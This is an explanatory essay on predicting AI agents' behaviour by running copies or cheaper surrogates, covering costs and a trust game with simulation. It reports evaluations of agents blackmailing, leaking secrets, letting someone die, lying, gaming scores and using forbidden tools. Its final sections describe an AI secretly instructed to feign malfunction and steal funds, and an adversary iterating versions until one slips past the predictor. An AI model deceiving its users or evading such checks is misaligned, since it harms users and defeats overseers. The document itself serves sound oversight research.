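| Behaviour | Target run on invented scenarios | Claude Sonnet 4 with the target's record | Average of other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminating between applicants | +0.14 | −0.04 | +0.31 |
| Using forbidden tools under pressure | +0.11 | +0.35 | +0.46 |
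| Answering exam questions correctly | +0.01 | +0.19 | +0.83 |
| Giving in to a user who disagrees | +0.29 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | −0.15 | +0.48 | +0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's booking policy | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Handing a customer over to a human | +0.25 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.26 | +0.66 | +0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | +0.56 | no score | +0.30 |

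Claude Sonnet 4 has no score in the last row because the researchers held that evaluation back from all tuning, which left no record for the model to read. On the other eight evaluations, the invented scenarios averaged about +0.11, compared with +0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.

A perfect copy given the wrong input can therefore predict worse than a different model with good records of the agent's behavior. Suppose a shop wants to know which complaints will lead its support agent to grant refunds against the rules. It could run a copy of the agent on invented complaints. If the real customers threaten to call a lawyer and the invented ones are polite, the copy will show only how the agent treats polite customers. A different model given a few hundred of the agent's real cases may predict that threats lead it to grant these refunds.

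This comparison covers only how well the predictions ranked the conditions. The invented scenarios gave better estimates of the actual rates, with an average error of 20 percentage points, compared with 23 for the target's predictions from the exact questions. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions have no comparable figure. Someone also has to observe the target to collect the records, and Blandfort and Pawar note that measuring the behaviour takes far more resources than any of the predictions. These results are not evidence against running a copy on the right input. Running the target again on the real questions would score close to the noise ceiling, since that is how the researchers measured the behaviour.

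Running the target clearly beat the alternatives only in the last row of the table. The evaluation in that row uses extreme situations devised by Anthropic, in which an agent can protect its goals or itself by blackmailing an executive, leaking secrets or letting someone die. Models differ more in these situations, so the average of the other models predicted the target less accurately. The invented scenarios apparently kept the central choice, and the target's behaviour in them followed its behaviour in the evaluation's own scenarios.

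The invented scenarios became less useful when GPT-5.5 could see the real ones while writing them, and the correlation on this evaluation fell from +0.56 to +0.27. GPT-5.5 reproduced the format, a session with an email inbox, but usually left out the combination of details that led models to make the harmful choice. The targets behaved well in nearly all the imitations of the lethal scenario, but in the original some of them let the person die up to 85% of the time.

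None of the fifteen methods scored above +0.24 on the airline policy, where the target's behaviour was most distinctive. These scores are rough because there were only seven conditions to predict. But this is the kind of case where there is most reason to run a copy and do the work of giving it the real input.

### Naming the target

A predictor with no records of the target can give another model the target's name, since that model's training data may include information about it. Blandfort and Pawar asked six models about each of the six by name. For accuracy in different exam subjects, the average correlation between predicted and actual results was +0.16 when a model was asked about its own name and +0.15 when it was asked about another's. All five of the other models predicted Llama 3.3 70B better (+0.29 to +0.50) than it predicted itself (+0.07). When asked about using forbidden tools,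 the models gave the same flat denial for every name.

When the models could see the exact exam questions, their predictions about another model correlated more strongly with their own results (+0.28) than with that model's (+0.21). A model that has just read a question has in effect begun to answer it, and its own answer seems to influence its prediction of the other model's. Some prompts are written to prevent this. For example, one in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) states that the predictor's goal is to predict the other AI's behaviour, not to answer the question itself.

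### Playing the target

The other approach is to tell a model to act as the target. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) tested how convincingly nine models could do this. The judge, a copy of the model being imitated, talked to a partner that was equally likely to be another copy or a different model told to imitate it. The judge then had to identify which it was. In a second version, the imitator could question the target before the test began.

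| Imitator | Judge fooled | Judge fooled after the imitator questioned the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 69% |
| Grok 4.20 | 57% | 54% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 40% | 43% |
| Ministral 8B | 38% | 19% |

The judges tended to accept whoever they were talking to. Across all nine models, they accepted genuine copies about 84% of the time and impostors 63% of the time (own arithmetic), so fooling a judge is weaker evidence of good imitation than it sounds. When GPT-5.4 was the impostor, judges accepted it about as often as a genuine copy.

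Questioning the target first made Gemini's imitation of Claude Opus nearly undetectable but made its imitation of Mistral Large worse. Mitropolsky and colleagues suggest that an imitator can exaggerate quirks in the few replies it has seen. Some judges did better in longer conversations. In a smaller test without the initial questioning, Claude Opus correctly distinguished its own copies from Gemini's imitations 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% of the time after three or more.

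A model can pass as the target without making the same choices. Judges asked about identity, style or similar signs in 88.5% of the conversations whose questions the researchers could classify, and about subjects such as mathematics, logic or facts in 62.6%. A model could pass many of these tests just by sounding like the target, as the early imitators of ChatGPT did.

Mitropolsky and colleagues also define a stricter standard that would be more useful for prediction. The imitator's output probabilities must be close to the target's in every possible context. Closeness is measured by total variation, which also determines a draft model's acceptance rate. The researchers point out that there is no good way to test whether a model meets this standard, because the number of contexts is unlimited.

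Few studies appear to have directly tested how often a role-playing model makes the same decision as its target. Games would suit such a test because moves can be compared exactly. Ye and colleagues' published chess results cover only GPT-5 predicting itself with less reasoning, so they don't show how well a different model would do.

### Forecasting from an example and an explanation

Researchers who study whether models explain themselves honestly have developed a related forecasting test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models see a question, the target's answer and a slightly altered question, and predict the target's answer to the altered one. They do this with and without the target's explanation of its first answer. The difference in accuracy, called the *simulatability gain*, measures how much the explanation helps. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict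 Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar procedure with people as well as language models.

The accuracy without an explanation matters more for choosing a surrogate, since it measures how well an untrained outsider can predict the target from so little. In a similar set-up, *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that predictors were 73.0% accurate when they did not see the rule the target claimed to follow. Training the target to behave more consistently with its stated rules raised this to 78.5%, and another form of training on its behaviour raised it to 81.5%, with the rules still hidden from the predictors. The researchers think the training pushed the target towards generic good behaviour, which any outsider could expect.

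## The cost of simulating a whole agent run, set against the stakes

Asking a cheaper model for a forecast takes one short exchange. A copy of an agent may have to work through dozens of steps before it reaches the decision being predicted, and each step costs money and takes time. Whether to run the copy depends on that money and time, how much more accurate the copy is than the cheaper model, and how much a correct prediction is worth.

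### What one run costs

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the program that runs an agent sends it the whole history again at every step. Suppose the first step's text (instructions, tool descriptions and the task) has c tokens, and each step adds g more. Over n steps, the model reads

n × c + g × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so it dominates in long runs.

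An agent run might take 50 steps, starting with 10,000 tokens of context and adding 2,000 at each step, 500 from the model and 1,500 from tools. In total, it would use 2.95 million input tokens and 25,000 output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the run would cost $12.30, including $11.80 for input (own arithmetic).

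Nearly all the text the model reads during a run is text it has already read. Providers therefore offer *prompt caching*, which stores the computation for text the model has already processed and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. Reading cached text usually costs about a tenth of the standard price, according to *Silent and Costly* (2026). For Opus 5.5 it costs a twentieth, or $0.20 per million tokens, but storing new text costs $5 per million instead of $4. The table prices the example run in three ways (own arithmetic).

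| | Tokens | No caching | Opus 5.5 with caching | Cached text at a tenth, no charge for storing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input | 108,000 | $0.43 | $0.54 | $0.43 |
| Reread input | 2,842,000 | $11.37 | $0.57 | $1.14 |
| Output | 25,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | | $12.30 | $1.61 | $2.07 |

Caching makes rereading cheaper, but the amount of rereading still grows with the square of the number of steps. A 100-step run would cost $4.18 with Opus 5.5 caching, 2.6 times the cost of a 50-step run, and $44.60 without caching (own arithmetic).

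The discount is easy to lose. Anthropic's cheaper form of storage lasts five minutes, so a tool that takes longer can force the model to process the whole history again at full price. A clock time at the top of the instructions has the same effect, because it changes the start of the prompt at every step. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured the savings on research agents with 10,000 tokens of instructions. Caching cut the cost by about 80% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Caching the instructions alone saved about as much as caching everything, because the instructions were long compared with the rest of the text. That would not work in the 50-step example, where caching only the first 10,000 tokens would still leave a bill of about $10.45 (own arithmetic).

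A copy can start partway through a run. Someone who has watched the target for 49 steps and wants to predict the 50th can give the copy the actual history, by then 108,000 tokens long. That prediction costs about $0.44, even without caching (own arithmetic). Predicting the outcome before the target starts costs the full price of simulating the run.

### From one run to a probability

When the target samples its tokens, estimating the probability p of a particular outcome takes repeated runs. After N runs, the standard error of the estimate is

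√(p(1 − p)/N)

For a given number of runs, the standard error of an estimated probability p is largest when p is 50%. Reducing it to 5 percentage points then takes 100 runs, compared with 36 when p is 90%. With Opus 5.5 caching, 100 runs of the example cost $161, compared with $1,230 without caching (own arithmetic).

Rare behaviour takes more runs to observe. If the agent does something harmful in 1% of its runs, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 299 runs, which cost about $480 (own arithmetic).

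The runs can be done in parallel because none depends on another's result. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spread their agent tests across hundreds of virtual machines and cut the time from weeks to hours. More machines don't shorten a single run, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait, but a 50-step run would then have to wait at every step.

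Someone who needs all the runs also has to wait for the slowest. In *AOSpec*'s measurements of command-line agents, half of the runs took less than 229 seconds, but 1% took more than 7,780 seconds (over two hours). Those runs covered many different tasks, and repeated runs of one task should vary less. Stopping early and counting only the finished runs would still be risky, because an agent that gets stuck may well make a different decision.

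### Measured bills

The cost in the example is close to what researchers have paid. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or about $1.84 each (own arithmetic).

That average covers models whose prices differed more than a hundredfold, from $0.10 to $15 per million input tokens. The *scaffold*, the program that supplies a model with prompts and tools, also had a large effect on cost. On a set of tasks that involve using websites, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 for the whole set, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, and their success rates differed by only two percentage points. A developer who wants the work done can choose the cheaper combination, but a predictor running a copy must use the agent's own scaffold, because changing the scaffold would change the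 agent.

The leaderboard has grown since then. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) counts 29,923 runs and 54 models, and notes that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are still missing because the tests are expensive. Testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks costs a median of about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). Single runs can be cheaper than the example, though. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), attempts at command-line tasks cost $0.47 to $0.77 each, including the models that checked the agent's work.

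Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed accounts in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They had eight models fix 500 real software bugs, four times each. Even with caching, rereading was Claude Sonnet 4.5's largest expense at every stage of the work, as it is in the last column of the table above. On a typical bug, the most expensive of a model's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

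It is therefore hard to know what a copy will cost before running it. Bai, Huang and colleagues asked the agents to inspect each bug and estimate how many tokens they would need. The estimates were too low for every model, and their correlation with actual token use was at most 0.39. For GPT-5.2, the estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task, but for two older Claude models it cost more than twice as much as the task. Human experts' difficulty ratings were also only a modest guide to token use.

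Models also tended to use more tokens on the bugs that none of them could fix. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more, apparently because it kept searching and rereading instead of stopping. Li and colleagues' predictor, which used records of past runs, was least accurate when the agent was about to fail. Running a copy would help most in those cases, but it may also take the most tokens there.

### Runs that cost hundreds of dollars

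Agents that work on hard problems for hours cost far more. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested five models on 68 unsolved mathematics problems associated with Paul Erdős. Each attempt could use up to $300 and 72 hours of working time, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Only GPT-6 Astra solved any, disproving one conjecture for $218 in 15 hours and proving another for $247 in 16 hours. Epoch AI measures spending at the models' standard prices, according to its *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

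Epoch also let Astra try the problems again with larger budgets and varying set-ups, which gives some evidence of how often such long runs reach the same result.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Running a single copy of Astra would have been enough to predict whether it would solve problem 74. On problem 1, a copy's success would have been little help in predicting the next attempt, although some of the variation between attempts may come from their different budgets and set-ups. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

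Always guessing "Astra will fail" would have been right on 66 of the 68 problems in the original test, or 97%, without using any compute. A perfect copy of Astra could have improved that accuracy by only 3 percentage points.

### A cheaper environment

A copy of an agent also needs something for its tools to act on. The real tools may be slow, and they may take actions that shouldn't be repeated, such as cancelling an order. One remedy is to run the exact copy of the agent in a surrogate environment.

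Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *OBSSPEC*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict what a command-line agent's tools would return. Its predictions matched the output exactly in 66.4% of 47,762 attempts. A prediction took 0.10 seconds on average, while running the tool took 1.69 seconds. The model was right 80% of the time when the agent displayed a file, because the agent had often written or read the same file earlier. It was right 48.5% of the time when the agent ran Python, and almost never when the agent asked for the date and time.

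Montgomery and colleagues used the predictions only to give the agent a head start, and discarded any step that was based on a wrong prediction. This made the agents 9 to 14% faster. An 8-billion-parameter predictor made fewer mistakes but took over three times as long to answer, so it saved no more time.

A copy that relied only on predicted outputs would be free-running. If the prediction errors were independent, it would get ten outputs in a row exactly right only 1.7% of the time (own arithmetic), although some errors, such as a wrong clock time, would be harmless.

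The slow tools are also the hardest to skip. *AOSpec* found that 17% of tool calls took 97% of the total tool time. The results of many slow calls depend on something outside the agent's text. For example, if the agent trains a small model and measures its accuracy, the only way to find out the accuracy is to run the training. A sensible compromise would be to predict the outputs of routine commands and run the rest in an isolated copy of the environment.

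This saves time and avoids damage, but it saves little money, because the copy still reads and writes the same tokens. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so searching the web at every step of a 50-step run would add only $0.50 (own arithmetic), plus the cost of reading the results.

A surrogate environment can go out of date when the agent changes, even if the tools stay the same, because a changed agent uses them differently. Montgomery and colleagues froze one predictor after 100 steps of the agent's training and kept updating another. By step 200, the frozen one was 4.8 percentage points less accurate, and the gap kept growing.

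### Which prices are falling

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model was best rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

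The estimates are uncertain, particularly for agents. For a test of difficult science questions, the yearly fall was 5.3-fold (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5). For fixing software bugs, the interval was 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall.

These falling prices help surrogates more than copies. The price of a given score falls mostly because newer models reach it with less computation, but a copy has to use the target's own weights. Gundlach and colleagues note that companies generally don't change a model's price after release, though Kapoor and colleagues point out that OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%. For open models, the cost of running the same weights can fall with the cost of hardware, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate drops by about 30% a year. If these trends continue, a copy of the newest agent will keep getting more expensive while surrogates get cheaper.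 However, these trends are based on scores, not on agreement with a target.

### When the copy pays for itself

Let V be the gain from a right prediction, meaning how much better off the predictor is after a right prediction than after a wrong one. Suppose the copy is right with probability A_copy and costs C_copy, and the surrogate is right with probability A_sur and costs C_sur. The copy is the better choice when

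(A_copy − A_sur) × V > C_copy − C_sur

Dividing the extra cost by the gap in accuracy gives the smallest V at which the copy is worthwhile. The table assumes the surrogate costs nothing (own arithmetic).

| Extra cost of the copy | 20-point gap | 5-point gap | 1-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.61 (50 steps, Opus 5.5 with caching) | $8 | $32 | $161 |
| $2.07 (cached text at a tenth) | $10 | $41 | $207 |
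| $12.30 (no caching) | $62 | $246 | $1,230 |
| $300 (Epoch's limit) | $1,500 | $6,000 | $30,000 |

In Xu and colleagues' tests, a second run of the target was 22 percentage points more accurate than their small trained model on one benchmark and about 1 point more accurate on another. If those gaps held for predicting the outcome of a whole run, a second run at $1.61 would be worthwhile when a wrong prediction costs more than about $7 in the first case and about $124 in the second (own arithmetic).

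The gap for a whole run may differ a lot from the gap for a single action. *AOSpec* reports that predictions of an agent's next tool call were exactly right 20.9% of the time, but predictions of the next three calls were right only 2.4% of the time, and predictions of the next five only 1.2%. If the misses were independent, the last figure would be about 0.04% (own arithmetic), so some stretches of a run must be much more predictable than others. The rule should use the accuracies for whatever the predictor needs to know, such as whether the customer gets a refund.

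V can differ greatly between agents that look equally good on a test. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card, and a test counts that as one failed task, the same as giving no answer. The rule also assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm. A shop that fails to foresee an improper refund may lose $200, while a false alarm takes a minute of somebody's time. The shop should multiply the frequency of each kind of error by its cost and compare the totals.

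On Epoch's problems, a $300 run of a copy would predict the outcome at most 3 percentage points more accurately than always guessing "fail". The run would be worth its cost only if each additional correct prediction were worth more than about $10,000 (own arithmetic). It might be worth that much to someone who cares mainly about the two successes, since always guessing "fail" misses both.

All of this assumes that the target behaves in the same way whether or not anyone simulates it.

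### Low stakes, many cases and short deadlines

Suppose the shop wants to predict which complaints its support agent will pass to a human, so that staff can be ready. A right prediction saves $5 of staff time. If the copy is 20 points more accurate than the surrogate, its extra accuracy is worth $1 per complaint. That is less than the $1.61 it costs, so the surrogate is better. If a wrong prediction instead cost the shop $100, the extra accuracy would be worth $20, and the shop should run the copy.

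The number of predictions matters because a trained surrogate has a fixed cost. Xu and colleagues trained their small model for telecom support on 60 of the target's runs. At $1.61 a run, those would cost about $97, plus a few minutes of training. In the $5 example, the surrogate saves a net $0.61 on each complaint, so it recovers that cost after about 160 complaints (own arithmetic), or sooner if the shop already has records of the agent's past cases. In the $100 example, the surrogate never recovers its fixed cost, because its mistakes lose more money per complaint than it saves.

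*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) proposes putting a dollar price on each error and each minute of waiting, and gives $1 per minute as reasonable when a person is waiting. If the 50-step run takes 10 minutes, the delay adds $10 to the cost of the copy. With a 20-point gap, V must then exceed $58 instead of $8 (own arithmetic). If the run would finish after a strict deadline, the copy can't be used at all, as in the chess experiment.

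A predictor can also use the rule to decide how many copies to run. For the earlier target that chooses A 70% of the time, using the majority of three copies rather than one costs an extra $3.22 and raises accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if V is above about $96. Going from three copies to eleven is worthwhile only if V is above about $234 (own arithmetic).

### Using the copy only where the surrogate is unsure

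A predictor can combine the two methods by running the surrogate first and the copy only when the surrogate's prediction has low confidence. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* studies the same arrangement, called a *cascade*, for answering questions with a small and a large model.

Suppose a surrogate is confident in 70% of cases. It is right in 95% of those and in half of the rest, while the copy is right in 97% of both groups. A right prediction is worth $20. In the confident cases, the copy's advantage is 2 percentage points, worth $0.40, which is less than the $1.61 it costs to run. In the rest, the advantage is 47 points, worth $9.40. The table shows the average result per case compared with using the surrogate alone (own arithmetic).

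| Method | Gain in accuracy | Value of the gain | Extra cost | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy on every case | 15.5 points | $3.10 | $1.61 | $1.49 |
| Copy only when the surrogate is unsure | 14.1 points | $2.82 | $0.48 | $2.34 |

If the surrogate is confidently wrong about the unusual cases, however, the cascade will never send them to the copy.

### Correcting many cheap runs with a few full ones

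Sometimes the predictor only needs to know how often the target does something over thousands of cases, not what it will do in any one. A few full runs can then correct the estimate from many surrogate runs, a method statisticians call *control variates*. *X4Val* (2026) applies the idea to robots and other systems that are expensive to test, and describes a close relative called *prediction-powered inference*.

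Suppose the shop wants to know how often its agent grants refunds against the rules:

1. It runs the surrogate on 10,000 complaints, and the surrogate grants an improper refund in 30% of them.
2. It picks 36 of those complaints at random and runs the copy on them too. The copy grants an improper refund in 12 (33.3%), and the surrogate had done so in 9 (25%).
3. The surrogate's rate on the 36 complaints was 5 points below its overall rate, so the sample probably contains fewer tempting cases than usual. The shop therefore raises the copy's figure by b × 5 points.

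The best value of b depends on how strongly the two models' results correlate. If b is 0.8, the estimate is 33.3 + 4, or 37.3% (own arithmetic).

When the surrogate runs are free and there are very many of them, the variance of this estimate after n full runs is

σ² × (1 − ρ²)/n

where σ² is the variance of the copy's results from case to case, and ρ is the correlation between the copy's results and the surrogate's. Without the surrogate, the variance would be σ²/n. With a correlation of 0.8, 1 − ρ² is 0.36, so 36 full runs are as precise as 100. At $1.61 each, they cost $58 instead of $161.

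Surrogate runs also cost a little. If each costs 2 cents, about 42 full runs and 480 surrogate runs give the same precision for about $77 in total (own arithmetic).

The surrogate needs to tend to grant refunds in the same cases as the target, but it does not have to be accurate on average. If it grants twice as many refunds as the target, the full runs reveal the excess and the correction removes it. *X4Val* describes finding a signal that is correlated closely enough as a central challenge of the method. For a yes-or-no decision that both models answer "yes" half the time, the correlation is twice the agreement rate, minus one, which gives these figures (own arithmetic).

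| Agreement between surrogate and copy | Correlation | Full runs needed to match 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.90 | 19 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 36 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 75 |
| 64% | 0.28 | 92 |

A surrogate that agrees with the target 75% of the time would reduce the number of full runs needed by only a quarter, and one that agrees 64% of the time would hardly reduce it at all. Randomness in the target further lowers the correlation between the surrogate and the target.

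The full runs must also be a random sample of the cases that matter. If the shop ran the copy only on its 36 shortest complaints to save money, it would learn the surrogate's error on short complaints, and the correction could be wrong for long ones.

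## A trust game in which simulation has a price

The rule for when running a copy is worth the cost holds the target's behaviour fixed. But a company can build its agent differently if it knows that somebody might run a copy of it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study this as a game in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do.

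### Alice and Bobble

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI *cooperates*, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to *defect*, which means pretending to malfunction while it moves all $150,000 to Bobble. The table shows what Alice and Bobble each gain, in thousands of dollars.

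| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice trusts it | Alice 25, Bobble 25 | Alice −100, Bobble 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusted the AI, Bobble would earn six times as much by defecting, so she walks out and nobody gains anything.

Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code. Alice can now pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in an isolated test environment and see what it does. She trusts the AI if it cooperates there and walks out if it doesn't. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulation is always accurate and that the AI can't react to being simulated.

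In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, an equilibrium with any trust requires both Alice and Bobble to be somewhat unpredictable. It isn't stable for Alice to simulate every time and Bobble to cooperate every time, because Alice could then save $7,000 by trusting the AI blindly. But if she always did that, Bobble could make more by defecting.

Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. On average, in thousands of dollars, Alice gains

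25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts blindly, and

25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates.

She is willing to do either only if the two are equal, so 100d = 7 and Bobble defects 7% of the time. If it defected less often, she would never simulate, and if it defected more often, she would never trust blindly.

Let q be the probability that Alice trusts blindly, and let her simulate otherwise. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. It earns 150 by defecting, but only if she trusts blindly, so defecting earns 150q on average. Bobble is indifferent between the two when 150q = 25, so Alice trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and simulates with probability 5/6.

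Alice's average gain is $25,000 × 0.93 − $7,000 = $16,250, and Bobble's is $25,000. Both do better than when Alice walked out. She still loses her $100,000 about 1.2% of the time, when Bobble defects and she hasn't checked (own arithmetic).

Sharing the code makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the game still has an equilibrium without trust. If Alice expects Bobble to defect more than 72% of the time, she leaves without simulating, because a simulation is too unlikely to change her decision to justify its $7,000 cost (own arithmetic). Bobble then gains nothing by becoming more honest, since Alice leaves before she can find out.

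### What a lower price changes

The *value of information* of a simulation is how much better Alice can expect to do by deciding after the simulation than by deciding without it. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. When d is below 20%, Alice would otherwise trust the AI, so the simulation saves her $100,000 whenever Bobble defects, or $100,000 × d on average. When d is above 20%, she would otherwise walk out, so the simulation lets her earn $25,000 whenever Bobble cooperates, or $25,000 × (1 − d) on average. The value peaks at $20,000, when d is 20%, and falls to zero if Bobble is certain to cooperate or certain to defect (own arithmetic).

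Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the simulator simulates only some of the time, the value of the information it gains equals the cost of simulating. The simulator would always simulate if the information were worth more than that, and never if it were worth less.

| Price of a simulation | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's gain | Bobble's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 83% | 23.75 | 25 |
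| 7 | 7% | 83% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 83% | 6.25 | 25 |

Alice simulates equally often at every price, because her rate of simulation has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on what she pays. Bobble's rate of defection has to keep Alice indifferent about whether to simulate, so it falls when the price falls. Each dollar off the price is worth $1.25 to Alice, because Bobble also defects less.

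The general result holds between *breakpoints*, prices at which the equilibrium changes abruptly. One breakpoint in this game is $20,000, the most that a simulation can be worth. Above that price, Alice never simulates, so the game is the same as the original. If somebody paid Alice to simulate, she would always do it, and Bobble would in effect have to commit to an action that she could see.

### When simulation does harm

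Kovařík and colleagues define a class of *generalized trust games*, in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the second player could openly commit to an action. They prove that, under a technical condition about ties, these games always gain an equilibrium that is better for both players when the price of simulation is low enough. In other games, simulation can hurt either player or both.

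The simulated player loses in a game of pure conflict, such as one where the simulator wins by guessing a number the other player picked. The simulator can lose too, even when simulation is free and optional. In the game below, the simulator chooses the row, and each cell lists the simulator's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the only equilibrium is Down and Left, which gives the simulator 2. With simulation, the other player can choose Right and rely on the simulator to see this and answer with Up. The simulator then gets 1, so it would have been better off unable to simulate. The original equilibrium still exists when simulation is free, but not if the simulator is rewarded for simulating.

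Cheap simulation hurts both players when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two people can start a business that earns each of them 100, and one of them then locks the profits behind a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords (own arithmetic), and a wrong guess would send the other partner to prison, so that partner doesn't guess. If that partner could cheaply simulate the choice of password, the money would not be safe, so the business would never start.

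In some games, both players prefer an intermediate price for simulation. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, either player can refuse to play, and the deal is unfair to the simulator if simulation never happens and unfair to the other player if it always happens. Working out whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is co-NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method.

### A surrogate that is sometimes wrong

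Alice could replace the $7,000 simulation with a surrogate that costs less and makes mistakes. The calculations in this subsection are own arithmetic and extend Kovařík and colleagues' game. Suppose the surrogate costs c and gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the AI is going to cooperate or defect, and that neither player can tell when it will be wrong. Alice trusts the AI if the surrogate predicts cooperation and walks out otherwise. Her average gain from checking is

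25(1 − d)(1 − e) − 100de − c

The surrogate costs her some good deals, because it raises false alarms about AIs that would have cooperated, and it lets some defecting AIs through. Setting this equal to 25(1 − d) − 100d, her gain from blind trust, gives

d = (c + 25e) / (100 − 75e)

with c in thousands of dollars. Alice's gain is 25 − 125d, as it was with the perfect simulation.

If she checks with probability s, Bobble earns 25(1 − se) on average by cooperating and 150(1 − s(1 − e)) by defecting. These are equal when

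s = 125 / (150 − 175e)

| Method | Bobble defects | Alice checks | Alice's gain | Bobble's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect simulation, $7,000 | 7.0% | 83% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| Surrogate, $100, wrong 5% of the time | 1.4% | 88% | $23,200 | $23,900 |
| Surrogate, $100, wrong 10% of the time | 2.8% | 94% | $21,500 | $22,600 |
| Surrogate, $100, wrong 14% of the time | 4.0% | 99.6% | $20,000 | $21,500 |
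| Surrogate, $100, wrong 15% of the time | No trust | 0% | $0 | $0 |

With a 10% error rate, the $100 surrogate is better for Alice than the perfect simulation. Bobble would prefer the perfect simulation, because the surrogate's errors sometimes lead Alice to turn away an honest AI. An exact copy would be better for Alice than this surrogate only if it cost less than about $2,800. It might well cost less, since the computation for a 50-step run can cost only a few dollars, and most of the $7,000 is presumably for the programmer's time.

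In this equilibrium, about 79% of the surrogate's warnings are false alarms, because Bobble rarely defects. Alice should still walk out when she gets a warning, because she stands to lose four times as much as she could gain.

Alice can no longer trust Bobble once the surrogate's error rate, e, exceeds one in seven, or about 14.3%. If she checks every time, Bobble earns 25(1 − e) by cooperating and 150e by defecting, so above this rate defecting pays more. Alice can't check any more often, so Bobble defects and she walks out. The $100 surrogate serves her better than the $7,000 simulation at error rates up to this threshold, but is worthless to her above it.

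Alice therefore needs a predictor that is right at least 86% of the time, while the one in Newcomb's problem needed barely more than 50%. The requirement is higher here because defecting is more tempting. If defecting earned Bobble only $50,000, Alice could tolerate an error rate of one in three. Xu and colleagues' small model matched 64 to 75% of its target's actions, which would not be accurate enough for Alice. It might do better on this decision, though, because choosing between two options is easier than naming an exact tool call.

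False alarms and misses also have different effects. Suppose the $100 surrogate raises false alarms on 10% of honest AIs but never misses a defection. Alice then loses some good deals whenever she checks, so Bobble can defect 2.5% of the time before she finds it worth checking more often. If the surrogate instead misses 10% of defections but never raises a false alarm, Bobble defects only about 0.1% of the time. Misses do little harm until they are common enough to make defection profitable, which happens here when the surrogate misses one defection in six.

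### An opponent that looks for the errors

Those results depend on Bobble not knowing when the surrogate will be wrong. A company that knows which surrogate Alice uses can test its AI with that surrogate before offering it to her. It could write several versions of the AI that all steal the money, in different ways or after different triggers, and submit one that the surrogate wrongly predicts won't steal.

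Suppose the surrogate has a 10% chance of missing each version, independently of the others. With two versions, Bobble has a 19% chance of finding one that gets through, which is already enough to destroy trust. With 22 versions, the chance is 90%. If the surrogate also raises false alarms on 10% of honest AIs, defecting has the higher expected payoff once the chance of a miss exceeds 15% (own arithmetic).

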